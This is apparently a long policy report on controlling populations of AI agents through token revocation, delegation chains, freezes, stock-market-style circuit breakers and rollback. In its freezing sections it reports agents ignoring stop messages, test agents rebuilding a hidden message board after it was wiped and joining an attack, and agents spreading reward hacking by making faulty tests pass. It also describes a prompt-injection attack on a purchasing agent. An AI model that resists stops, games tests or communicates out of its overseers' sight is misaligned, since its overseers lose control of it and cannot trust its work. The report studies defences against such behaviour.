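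To withdraw the permission, the manager clicks "disconnect" and the platform sends the bank a revocation request. The standard for such requests, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), requires the bank to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends the same for access tokens. If the bank cancels only the refresh token, the platform can't renew its access, but the current access token works until it expires.

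The bank's reply is also weak evidence that a token has been cancelled. Under the standard, the bank sends the same success code whether it has cancelled a working token or received one that was already invalid. A platform that submits the wrong string by mistake would therefore get the success code too. A later payment request that the bank refused gives an auditor stronger evidence.

### Three ways to check a token

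Many access tokens are self-contained. They include the permission, the expiry time and the issuer's signature, so a service can check them without contacting anyone. The blog API Evangelist (2026) points out that the signature proves only that the issuer once granted the permission, and that the signature stays valid after the issuer has closed the account. A revocation therefore takes effect only when the token expires or newer information reaches the service.

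*Short-lived tokens* expire after a few minutes, and the issuer refuses to renew them once the principal withdraws consent. Services need no new software, but the issuer must process more renewals. If each of the hypothetical host's 200,000 agents holds one token, one-hour tokens require 4.8 million renewals a day and five-minute tokens require 57.6 million.

*Revocation lists* let a service look up many tokens at once. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a version that was in the final editing queue for internet standards in November. Each token carries a position in a list, and the bits at that position mark the token as valid, invalid or suspended. The issuer signs the list, and services download it at intervals. With two bits per token, a list for 200,000 tokens is 50 kilobytes before compression. Because a service downloads the whole list, the issuer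 does not learn which agent the service is dealing with.

In a *live check*, a service checks a token with its issuer every time the token is used. In Richer's *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (2015), the service sends the token to the issuer, which replies whether the token is active and may add what it permits and when it expires. The hypothetical host's agents would cause 288 million such checks a day, or about 3,300 a second. A service can reduce this load by storing the answers for a while, but a revoked token then keeps working until the stored answer expires. Richer suggests that highly sensitive services not store answers.

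| Method | Delay after revocation | Load from 200,000 agents | If the service can't reach the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens | Up to an hour | 4.8 million renewals a day | Tokens work until they expire |
| Five-minute tokens | Up to five minutes | 57.6 million renewals a day | The same, so an outage stops healthy agents within minutes if they can't renew either |
| Revocation list, new copy every five minutes | About five minutes | 288 downloads a day by each service | The service uses its old copy until the list expires |
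| Live check, no stored answers | Seconds | 288 million checks a day | The service must refuse every token or accept tokens it cannot check |

A bank that issues its own tokens can run a live check in its own database, so for payments the fastest method may also add little overhead. The overhead matters more when the issuer and the service are separate organisations, for example when a dozen suppliers accept tokens from a firm's identity provider.

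Network failures affect live checks the most, because the service can't ask the issuer whether a token has been revoked. A hospital might decide to keep accepting tokens from its scheduling agents during an outage, while a bank would probably refuse payments. But the hospital's policy gives anyone holding a revoked token a reason to attack its connection to the issuer. A service can limit the problem by using short-lived tokens for reading data and live checks for payments and deletions.

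### How many actions still get through

The number of actions that agents can take after someone decides to revoke their permission is at most

actions = agents × action rate × (remaining token life + propagation delay)

The propagation delay is the time between the decision to revoke an agent's permissions and the issuer acting on it. An agent may get a new token just before the issuer stops renewing, so it can keep its access for up to the propagation delay plus the token's lifetime.

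Suppose the host revokes the permissions of 1,000 agents, each taking one action a minute. If propagation is instant, the agents can take up to 60,000 further actions (1,000 × 60) with one-hour tokens, and up to 5,000 with five-minute tokens. These maximums assume that every agent renewed its token just before the decision. If renewals are spread evenly over time, the expected figures are half as large.

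A propagation delay of one minute adds 1,000 actions in either case, which is small compared with 60,000 but a fifth of 5,000. Shortening the token life further therefore helps little unless the issuer also reacts quickly. For a revocation list, the age of the service's copy replaces the token life in the formula. A live check with no stored answers and a two-second delay allows about 33 actions.

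In the worst case, where every action is a €500 payment, 60,000 actions would cost €30 million and 5,000 would cost €2.5 million. South suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows, because time limits work poorly for fast agents. If each one-hour token allowed only ten payments, the 1,000 agents could make at most 10,000 payments, worth €5 million, before their tokens ran out.

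The formula covers only actions taken after the decision to revoke. If nobody notices the fault for a day, the same 1,000 agents take 1.44 million actions before that decision, so a host with five-minute tokens and poor monitoring is still badly exposed.

### Sub-agents and delegation chains

Agents can pass work, and the permission to do it, to other agents. The firm's accounts agent might give a payments sub-agent permission to pay one supplier, and the sub-agent might use a payment-routing agent at another company. If each agent holds its own token, cancelling the accounts agent's token may leave the other two tokens valid. Lodderstedt and colleagues largely let each issuer decide whether cancelling one token also cancels related ones.

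South compares two ways for an agent to pass a permission to a sub-agent. The agent can ask the original issuer for a narrower token, which takes time but lets the issuer keep track of every descendant. Some newer token formats let the agent make the narrower token itself, without contacting anyone. The issuer may then not know the sub-agent exists, and South calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved".

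One revocation can still reach every descendant if each token carries its whole ancestry. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, works this way. A chain for the supplier's invoice could look like this:

| Link | Token | Permission | Expires | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm to accounts agent | 5531 | Pay any supplier up to €500 | 18:00 | The bank, with the firm's consent |
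| Accounts agent to payments sub-agent | 5531-A | Pay this supplier up to €450 | 09:30 | Accounts agent |
| Payments sub-agent to routing agent | 5531-A-1 | Pay this supplier €412.60 once | 09:20 | Payments sub-agent |

When the routing agent asks for the payment, the bank checks each link from the last back to the first. It confirms that the signature is valid, that the permission is no wider than the one above it, and that nobody has revoked it. If the firm has cancelled token 5531, the bank refuses the payment, even if the firm has never heard of the routing agent. A bank that checked only token 5531-A-1 would miss the cancellation, so each link must identify its parent and show where the bank can look up its status.

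*AGENTCAP* requires a new check of every link in a chain at each use, even if an earlier check found the chain valid. This multiplies the load and makes the payment depend on more systems. If three companies keep the revocation records and each is reachable 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the bank can complete the check 99.7% of the time.

Another approach makes sub-agents' credentials lapse automatically. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that stay valid only while the parent agent regularly proves it is still live. Once the parent stops, its descendants lose access after a limited period called the zombie window. A broken connection between parent and child has the same effect, so healthy agents would sometimes lose access too.

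Within a single platform, the platform's own records may be enough to trace an agent's descendants. *xChk* (2026) reports on a working system that records each agent's parents and children. When an agent is deleted, the software searches this record and revokes the keys of every descendant. It cannot find descendants that the platform never recorded, such as a routing agent that a sub-agent hired on its own initiative.

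Cascades can also revoke too much. Suppose two firms share an agent that checks invoices, and one of them withdraws its permission. Cancelling everything below that firm's accounts agent would cut off the other firm as well. *VERA* (2026) avoids this by revoking a single link in the network of delegations. If G is the whole network and e the withdrawn link, the agents that lose all their authority are

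reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

These are the agents that at least one principal's permission could reach before the link disappeared, but that no principal's permission can reach afterwards. The invoice checker is not among them, because the second firm's permission still reaches it. *VERA* also finds that revocations that cascade only through one deployer's agents miss descendants in other organisations.

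The invoice checker must still stop working for the first firm. Zhu and Wang (2026) warn in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a shared agent could otherwise finish the first firm's tasks under the second firm's permission. In their design, the agent may continue a task only if it explicitly ties the task to a permission that is sufficient without the revoked one. Each task therefore needs a record of whose authority it uses, like the principal field in an audit log.

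### Work already in progress

Zhu and Wang are mainly concerned about work that continues after the permission for it has been revoked. Suppose an agent schedules a payment for Friday and the manager revokes the agent's token on Wednesday. If the bank checked the token only when it accepted the order, the payment still goes through on Friday. Queued messages, reserved goods and automatic retries can cause the same problem.

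An instruction that an agent has already sent to another company may still take effect after the agent's process has ended and its token has been revoked. The usual signs of a successful stop do not rule this out. A confirmed cancellation shows that one system accepted a request to cancel, a closed process shows that one program ended, and a revoked token shows that its issuer will no longer accept it.

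Zhu and Wang add what they call a fence, a point after which a connected service refuses any new action that relies on the old permission. They tested it in simulations that involved no real outside companies. In three runs, the software cancelled the task or withdrew the permission at its source, but the service still carried out an action scheduled earlier. The service refused the action in both runs that added a fence, and in one run with a restart and one with an outdated process.

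The method returns one of three results: the old permission can cause nothing further, it still can, or its status is unknown. A service that doesn't reply counts as unknown, however long the wait. A regulator could ask hosts to report one of these results after an emergency revocation, because a statement that all tokens are invalid would not account for Friday's payment. The method depends on a complete list of the services an agent used, and it does not reverse actions that those services accepted before the fence.

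### Copied keys, shared accounts and services that never check

Some credentials are hard to withdraw because they were never meant for agents. An agent that logs in through a browser may use its owner's password, which the owner can revoke only by changing it. Many services also issue keys that work for anyone who holds them and never expire. When keys leak, as they did through Moltbook, their owners have to replace each one at the service that issued it.

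An issuer can tie a token to a secret that only the rightful agent holds, so a copied token is useless by itself. API Evangelist notes that this doesn't help with outdated permissions, since the rightful agent can keep using its token after the principal has withdrawn consent.

Shared service accounts have a different drawback. If an average customer's 20 agents all use one key, revoking it to stop one agent also stops the other 19. The customer may hesitate to revoke the key when speed matters, because it would then have to give each of those 19 a new one.

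A service that accepts self-contained tokens and never contacts the issuer will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, so the issuer's only protection is to make such tokens short-lived. If the service has issued a permanent key and offers no way to cancel it, the platform can delete its own copy, but other copies will still work. A rule for critical platforms could forbid hosts from connecting agents that have payment or administrative powers to such services.

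### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) deals with many of these weaknesses. It is non-binding joint guidance from six security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). CISA (2026), one of the six, announced it on 1 May.

The agencies recommend least privilege, giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. Each agent should have its own identity with its own cryptographic keys, and an organisation should refuse any agent or key that is missing from a trusted register. Credentials should expire when the job ends, and agents should receive credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them. Agents should not change their own privileges. They should delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time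 and a recorded chain of grants.

One example in the guidance is an agent that handles purchasing. To save effort, its organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, when it installs the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses and sends the agent carefully worded requests. In response, the agent changes contracts and approves payments, which the attacker could not have done directly. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy" because it misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf.

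Revocation is difficult here because the attacker doesn't need a stolen credential. The payments come from a trusted agent with a valid token, so the logs look normal. Disconnecting the tool would end the attack, but someone first has to work out which tool was responsible. Until then, the organisation has to revoke the purchasing agent's permissions, which also stops its legitimate purchases. Least privilege helps more than fast revocation, because an attacker can't trick an agent into changing contracts if it lacks permission to do so.

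In another example, an attacker takes over the scheduling component of a customer-support agent, which still relies on stored authorisation decisions. The attacker then reaches agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend verifying identity and permission for every request at a central decision point. This is the fastest method in the table above, but it makes all agents depend on one system, and the guidance does not cover what a hospital should do when that system fails. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude much of the work that makes a host critical.

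### Identity standards

Revoking an agent's permissions across companies requires a shared way of naming agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a February concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes building on existing standards. OAuth would handle permissions and OpenID Connect logins. SPIFFE, a framework, gives running programs cryptographic identities. SCIM, which companies use to open and close staff accounts, could create and remove agent identities in many systems at once.

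SCIM matters because revoking a token does not remove the agent's identity. South warns that a compromised agent may lose its credentials but keep its registration and trusted status, and could later obtain new credentials. He recommends deleting the identity and informing every connected system. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a standard way for companies to notify each other of security events, could deliver these messages almost immediately.

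NIST's paper raises more questions than it answers, including how to revoke agents' keys and how to handle delegation. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so it applies better to a firm's agents inside the firm's own systems than to an unknown agent that contacts a bank.

The paper drew over 600 formal responses, and Galluzzo (2026) was due to present the results in November in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The demonstration project was still only planned at that point. NIST has moved faster on tokens in general. In September, it and CISA issued final guidelines for federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*).

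### Who should be able to revoke

The principal, the platform, the connected service and a regulator can each have good reasons to withdraw a permission, and each could misuse the power.

| Who revokes | Good reason | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | It no longer needs or trusts the agent | Cancelling access after goods arrive but before the agent pays; a hostile employee cutting off every agent |
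| Platform | Many customers' agents share a fault | Punishing a customer who plans to move to a rival host |
| Connected service | An agent makes suspicious requests | Blocking outside agents to favour its own |
| Regulator | Harm crosses several companies | Cutting off a critic, a newspaper or a political opponent |

The principal has the strongest claim to revoke an agent's permissions, because they were the principal's to give. A platform should not be able to make disconnecting an agent harder than connecting it. The platform and the connected service also need to be able to revoke permissions without asking the principal, since a fault at three in the morning could affect 10,000 customers while they are asleep. Requiring prompt notice, a stated reason and a way to appeal would make it harder for either to cut off a competitor and use security as an excuse.

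Current standards give a regulator little direct access. Under the revocation standard, an issuer accepts a revocation request only from the software it issued the token to. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for outside parties, such as a security tool or an identity provider, to ask an issuer to revoke all of one user's tokens. A regulator could use a similar channel, but an emergency order might concern all agents with the same faulty model version, whoever their users are. The host would first have to find those agents in its log.

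Looker and colleagues allow a body other than the issuer to maintain the revocation list, and mention regulatory reasons for doing so. A regulator or an independent body could then suspend tokens without waiting for the host. But anyone who stole that body's signing key could stop every agent on the list, and an official could suspend an opponent's agents without the host's knowledge. If the regulator instead orders the host to suspend the tokens, the response is slower, but the host can challenge the order.

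Suspension is safer than permanent revocation when the evidence is weak, because the principal doesn't have to grant access again if the suspicion proves wrong. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) goes further and separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use. On a first warning, a bank could lower an agent's payment limit from €500 to zero and still let it read statements.

None of the other three parties should be able to widen a permission or restore one that the principal has withdrawn. A hostile or mistaken official could then interrupt a firm's payments but could not use the emergency power to make a payment.

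## Freezing one agent or a whole population

An agent whose bank token has been revoked can still read, plan and send messages. Freezing the agent stops everything it does, including its useful work. When a host freezes thousands of agents at once, the interruption can do more harm than the fault that prompted it.

### From slowing to deleting

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build increasingly severe controls, from throttling and pausing to isolation and termination. The table applies such a scale to an agent that pays suppliers' invoices.

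| Measure | What happens to the agent | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | It may make one payment an hour instead of one a minute | The host lifts the limit |
| Pausing | It waits before its next step | Automatically after a set time, or when a person approves the step |
| Isolating | It can work on files it already has but cannot reach other agents or outside services | The host reconnects it |
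| Freezing | It takes no further steps, and the host keeps its memory and tasks | Someone decides that a restart is safe |
| Deleting | The host erases the agent and its memory | It is permanent unless the host has a saved copy |

Some engineers use "pause" for any stop that allows a restart. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) adds finer interventions, such as changing the details of an action or deferring it until some condition holds.

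Deleting an agent is rarely necessary in an emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accepts containment that leaves a system out of human control in existence, as long as the system can no longer operate freely. A properly frozen agent meets that condition, and investigators can still examine its memory.

None of these measures should depend on the agent's cooperation. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), researchers sent stop messages to agents mid-task. Two OpenAI models never stopped, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. Agents can also obey too readily. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had copied its owner's display name. A host therefore has to enforce a freeze in its own software and verify who ordered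 it.

### A freeze step by step

Suppose the host with 200,000 agents discovers that some of them are paying forged invoices. It first uses the model, tool and customer fields in its log to select which agents to stop.

It then blocks their new actions, which is hard to do completely. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, and none reliably stopped every action that its controls appeared to stop. Five let a person approve an action before the agent takes it. In all five, if an agent requested a payment and an email in parallel, holding the payment for approval did not hold the email. Some actions also went through after a framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout. With live AI models, actions went ahead despite a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time,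 which avoids the problem, but a prompt injection could cause it again.

Khan's remedy is a separate program, outside the framework, that must approve every action before it takes effect. It blocked all the failures in the tests, added about a millisecond per change and could approve about 12,000 actions a second. The hypothetical host's agents take about 3,300 actions a second, so such a program could keep up, provided no action can bypass it.

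The host then has to deal with actions already in progress. If the bank has not yet received a payment request, the host can cancel it. If the bank has accepted the request, the host should let the payment finish, ask the bank for the result and record it. Otherwise the agent may restart, find an invoice that still looks unpaid, and pay it again. Khan found that LangGraph, one of the six frameworks, could repeat an action in this way after a pause. If the bank does not answer, a person has to check the payment before the agent restarts.

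The host then copies each agent's memory, task list and recent model output, and protects the matching log entries from deletion. At an assumed 10 megabytes per agent, copies of all 200,000 would take up 2 terabytes, so storage needs do not justify skipping this step. The host must make the copies before any repair, because a repair may overwrite the evidence.

Customers, connected services and other agents also need to know which agents have stopped. An agent waiting for a reply from a frozen one might keep retrying, or pass the job to another agent with the same fault. Perez compares this to railways, where a passenger can raise the alarm in one carriage but controllers have to account for the trains behind.

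Finally, someone has to decide when the agents may restart. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found only seven with binding requirements on stopping, none of which fully sets out when operation may resume. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) would allow a full restart once people have classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. *AIR* (2026), a design for handling incidents with agents, adds a rule that checks future plans for the action that caused the incident. A host could also restart a few agents first and hold their payments for approval, because an agent that seems to work normally may still carry a malicious instruction. Tran mentions injections on Moltbook that agents stored and acted on later.

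### Choosing which agents to stop

The best way to select agents depends on what went wrong, and investigators may not know that at the start.

| Select by | Suits | May miss | May stop needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | A bad model update | Agents on other models that read the same malicious text | Every healthy agent on that version |
| Tool | A faulty or hijacked payment connector | Agents that acted on the tool's output without using the tool | Agents that use the tool's unaffected functions |
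| Customer | A stolen account or a bad instruction | The same fault at other customers | The customer's unrelated agents |
| Contact | A fault that spreads through messages or shared files | Contact outside the platform's records | Agents that read the faulty output but ignored it |

A host can only select which agents to freeze by traits it has recorded. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. As Perez recounts, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

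Choosing which agents to freeze by contact requires a record of what each agent has read. In March, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) listed as future work a quarantine that freezes affected agents and lets others continue. In November, *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) presented a working system that records which agent used which output and, after an alert, follows those links forward to find every agent that the faulty output has reached.

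In one test, a smart-home assistant used a planner's corrupted schedule. When the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started answering requests, the fault had typically reached 15 of 81 tasks. Seven wrong commands had already gone to a lamp, and 13 more could still be prevented. Almost none of those 13 existed yet, so emptying the queue of pending commands would not have stopped them.

Zhan and colleagues also measured the effects of stopping too few or too many agents. With the standard controls in A2A, a Google protocol through which agents hand each other work, cancelling only the faulty agent prevented all further wrong actions in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent worked in all 42 but preserved none of the healthy work at risk. Freezing only the agents that the faulty output had reached also worked in all 42, and typically preserved 83% of that work. A more selective version,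 which blocks only particular actions, typically preserved all of it.

These results depend on every message and action passing through the system, and they come from small groups of agents. When the researchers spread 63 agents over as many as 63 sites, records arrived up to 91 seconds late, and only one of 22 runs stopped every wrong action after the alert. The hypothetical host has over 3,000 times as many agents.

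Agents may also communicate through channels the host doesn't monitor. Before the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI's test agents built a message board inside a shared software repository. According to Zhan and colleagues, staff halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports a milder case in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German message board. A host's log might show this activity only as ordinary website visits. Freezing the agents is therefore not enough if their replacements can still use the same channel.

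When the evidence is uncertain, a simple rule can help. If p is the probability that an agent in some group is affected, L the hourly loss from leaving an affected agent running, and C the hourly cost of stopping a healthy one, freezing the group is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an affected invoice agent loses €1,000 an hour and freezing a healthy one costs its owner €10 an hour. Freezing the whole group then saves money if more than about 1% of the agents are affected. If a hospital's scheduling agent loses the same amount when affected but costs €4,000 an hour when idle, the threshold rises to 80%. The same level of suspicion can therefore justify freezing all the invoice agents and none of the scheduling agents. This calculation is crude because it puts a price on delayed operations and ignores the chance that an affected agent will affect others.

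### How one agent's fault reaches others

One agent's misbehaviour can be a sign that others will misbehave too, since they may run the same model or use the same tool. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misbehaviour prompted by an agent's context might be correlated across instances. Misbehaviour can also spread between agents. According to the technology site tbreak, Google DeepMind put 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, and one found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Fake solutions spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes and filed complaints but had no tools to stop the spread.

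*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of spread, with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Vaid wrote down the design and planned analysis before each experiment. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit them, and told agents that could not finish to stop and explain why. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

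When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each member's work and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

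Some agents still copied a cheat after it had been caught. When agents were told in a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them also cheated. If a host freezes the cheating agent but leaves its work in a shared folder, other agents can still learn from it. Locking the folder as part of the freeze seems sensible, though Vaid has not yet tested whether removing rejected work stops the spread.

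The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence of causation than the team experiments, because after the first round Vaid did not decide which agents had cheating neighbours. It still suggests that contact with a cheater is a useful way to choose which agents to freeze.

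Warnings can slow the spread of cheating without stopping anyone's work. In networks where honest agents warned that the test was faulty, cheating was at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. But warnings work less well once the record has marked the cheat as accepted. In a team experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the record did not label the cheat.

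In the same study, when agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. A host might therefore restart agents with fresh conversations and brief notes, and keep their full memories for investigators.

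These percentages may not carry over to open platforms such as Moltbook. Every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass, and 14 of the 17 experiments used only one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats readily. On Moltbook, agents have different owners and instructions, rarely answer one another, and do not share a graded task. Open platforms also attract attackers who write posts to manipulate agents, which the study did not include, so the spread on these platforms could be slower or faster. The experiments more closely resemble conditions on a business host, where a customer's 20 agents may run on one model and build on each other's work.

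### The cost of waiting and the harm of stopping

Suppose a fault affects 20 of the host's agents and the number doubles every ten minutes. After t minutes, the number affected is

20 × 2^(t/10)

In an hour, the number of affected agents doubles six times, from 20 to 1,280. If each affected agent takes one wrong action a minute, they take about 18,000 in the first hour and another 18,000 in the next ten minutes. At this rate the fault would reach all 200,000 agents in about two and a quarter hours. Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of agents to affect, but an early delay still allows many more wrong actions.

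Suppose the host could immediately freeze 2,000 suspects, including all 20 affected agents, and needed an hour to clear the other 1,980. The freeze would delay up to 119,000 ordinary actions but prevent the 18,000 wrong ones. This is clearly worthwhile for invoices, since most can wait an hour, but much less clearly so for agents that schedule operations or watch for intruders. Releasing healthy agents as soon as the host clears them would reduce the harm. Zhan and colleagues' more selective method similarly starts with a wide barrier and narrows it once the records are complete.

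Operators in other industries have long known that an abrupt stop can be dangerous. Perez explains that cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause the release that its operators want to prevent, so they shut it down in a fixed order and bring it to a safe state that engineers defined in advance. Perez notes that the EU's AI Act also refers to a "safe state" but does not specify what counts as one. What counts as a safe state for an agent depends on the work it is doing.

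| Agents' task | Harm if they stop | Safe default state | Manual fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices and wages | Late wages and missed deliveries | Hold new payments and keep a list of what is due | Staff make urgent payments through the bank's own site |
| Scheduling operations | Cancelled or clashing operations | Keep the last approved schedule | Staff handle changes by hand |
| Security monitoring | Intruders go unnoticed | Keep existing blocks in place and send alerts to people | Security staff watch the most important systems |

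A default state works only for a limited time. Yesterday's operating schedule is safe to use until an emergency patient arrives, and the hospital in the earlier example could manage by hand for three days. A default state also requires people who know the work and can log in without the agents. If a host freezes security agents, an attacker may get in unnoticed, and an attacker who knows what triggers a freeze could provoke one. A host should therefore be able to freeze payment agents without freezing the agents that guard its own systems.

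### Stock-market circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have for decades used the kind of "circuit breakers" that Chan has in mind for agents. In the United States, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. A separate rule pauses a single stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a set band for 15 seconds, much as a host might freeze one agent.

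South Korea also sometimes halts only some traders. On 6 November 2026, its main index fell more than 8% and the exchange stopped all trading in that market for 20 minutes, the market's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Soon after trading resumed, the exchange issued a "sidecar" order that curbed only computer-driven trading, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026).

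The US market hit the 7% threshold for a trading halt four times in March 2020. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market and did no harm. The working group consisted of exchanges, their industry regulator and advisers from large trading firms, so it was partly judging its own system. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and trading costs rose immediately after trading resumed, but that buyers returned to the stocks that had fallen hardest.

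A circuit breaker can also hasten the fall it is meant to stop. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt and so sell before it begins, which pushes prices towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. The researchers also examined trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility and trading rose as the market approached a halt (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). But WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the four halts of March 2020.

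Four halts in one month are a small sample, and the threshold may matter more than whether a market has a circuit breaker. China set its threshold at 5% in January 2016, but the market hit the limit on two of the first four days and regulators quickly abolished the scheme. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the magnet-effect study, told Vereckey that a threshold should reflect a market's normal volatility, and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorder as well as falling prices.

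Agent platforms could also have a magnet effect, because customers who expected a freeze might rush to send their payments first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, which would reduce the benefit of rushing. If a host held every large payment for ten minutes, a freeze would also stop any that agents had ordered in the previous ten minutes.

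The stock-market analogy has limits, first because no single public number like the S&P 500 shows when an agent population is in trouble. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests watching for sudden rises in transactions between agents or in the rate at which they create new tools. But transactions also surge on payday, so a fixed limit could freeze agents that are working normally every month.

Exchanges can reopen after 15 minutes because a pause gives people time to gather information and reconsider. Waiting does not fix a frozen agent, so an automatic restart resumes the fault unless someone has repaired it. Exchanges also share one set of rules and can stop trading everywhere at once, whereas an agent population may run on several hosts and on individual owners' machines. Investors still own the same shares during a halt, but freezing an agent partway through a task may leave an invoice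 paid and unrecorded, or an operating theatre double-booked.

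## Rollback: restoring agents and undoing what they did

Freezing agents that have paid forged invoices does not recover the money or remove the malicious instruction from the agents' memory. To put this right, a host may have to return to an earlier version of its software, restore the agents' memory from a saved copy, and recover the payments. "Rollback" can mean any of these operations. A host controls its own software and its agents' memory, but it needs help from banks, suppliers and customers to reverse a payment, and some actions are irreversible.

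### Versions, memory and outside effects

If a model update makes invoice agents misread decimal points, the host can switch them back to the previous model, just as software companies routinely reverse a bad release. For such reversals, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a recovery package that may include the earlier settings, matching versions of tools, and the steps for converting the agents' memory back to an older format. Switching back works only if the model provider still offers the old model, and it can reopen a security hole that the update had closed.

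Returning an agent to an older model does not change the agent's memory. If the agent has stored a fraudster's account number as the supplier's, the older model will pay the fraudster too. Restoring the memory from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state, removes the false number if the host made the copy before the agent stored that number. Neither step returns money that has already left the firm's account.

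| Operation | What it changes | Whose help the host needs | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | Model, standing directions or tools | The model provider's | Agents' memory and outside effects |
| Restore from a checkpoint | Memory and task lists | Usually nobody's | Outside effects and any fault in the software |
| Undo outside effects | Payments, messages and records in other systems | Banks, suppliers and recipients | The fault that caused the actions |

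An order to "roll back" 2,000 agents would therefore be ambiguous. A host could comply by restoring all 2,000 from yesterday's checkpoint without recovering any of the payments they had made.

### Checkpoints and what they preserve

A checkpoint of the accounts agent would contain its recent conversation, its stored notes, its task list and its progress on each task. Tallam points out that the overhead of saving this grows with the amount of text the agent is working with, and recommends saving only what has changed since the previous checkpoint. At 10 megabytes per agent, a week of hourly copies of all 200,000 agents on the hypothetical host would take up 336 terabytes. If 1% of each agent's state changes in an hour, one full copy and 167 sets of changes would take up about 5.3 terabytes.

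Frequent checkpoints don't help much if the host can't tell which ones are clean. Suppose an agent reads a forged notice on Monday and stores the false account number it contains. The agent first pays an invoice to that account on Thursday, and somebody notices on Friday. Wednesday's checkpoint already contains the false number, though it looks safe because the agent had not yet done anything wrong. Monday morning's checkpoint, taken before the agent read the notice, is clean but lacks most of a week's legitimate work.

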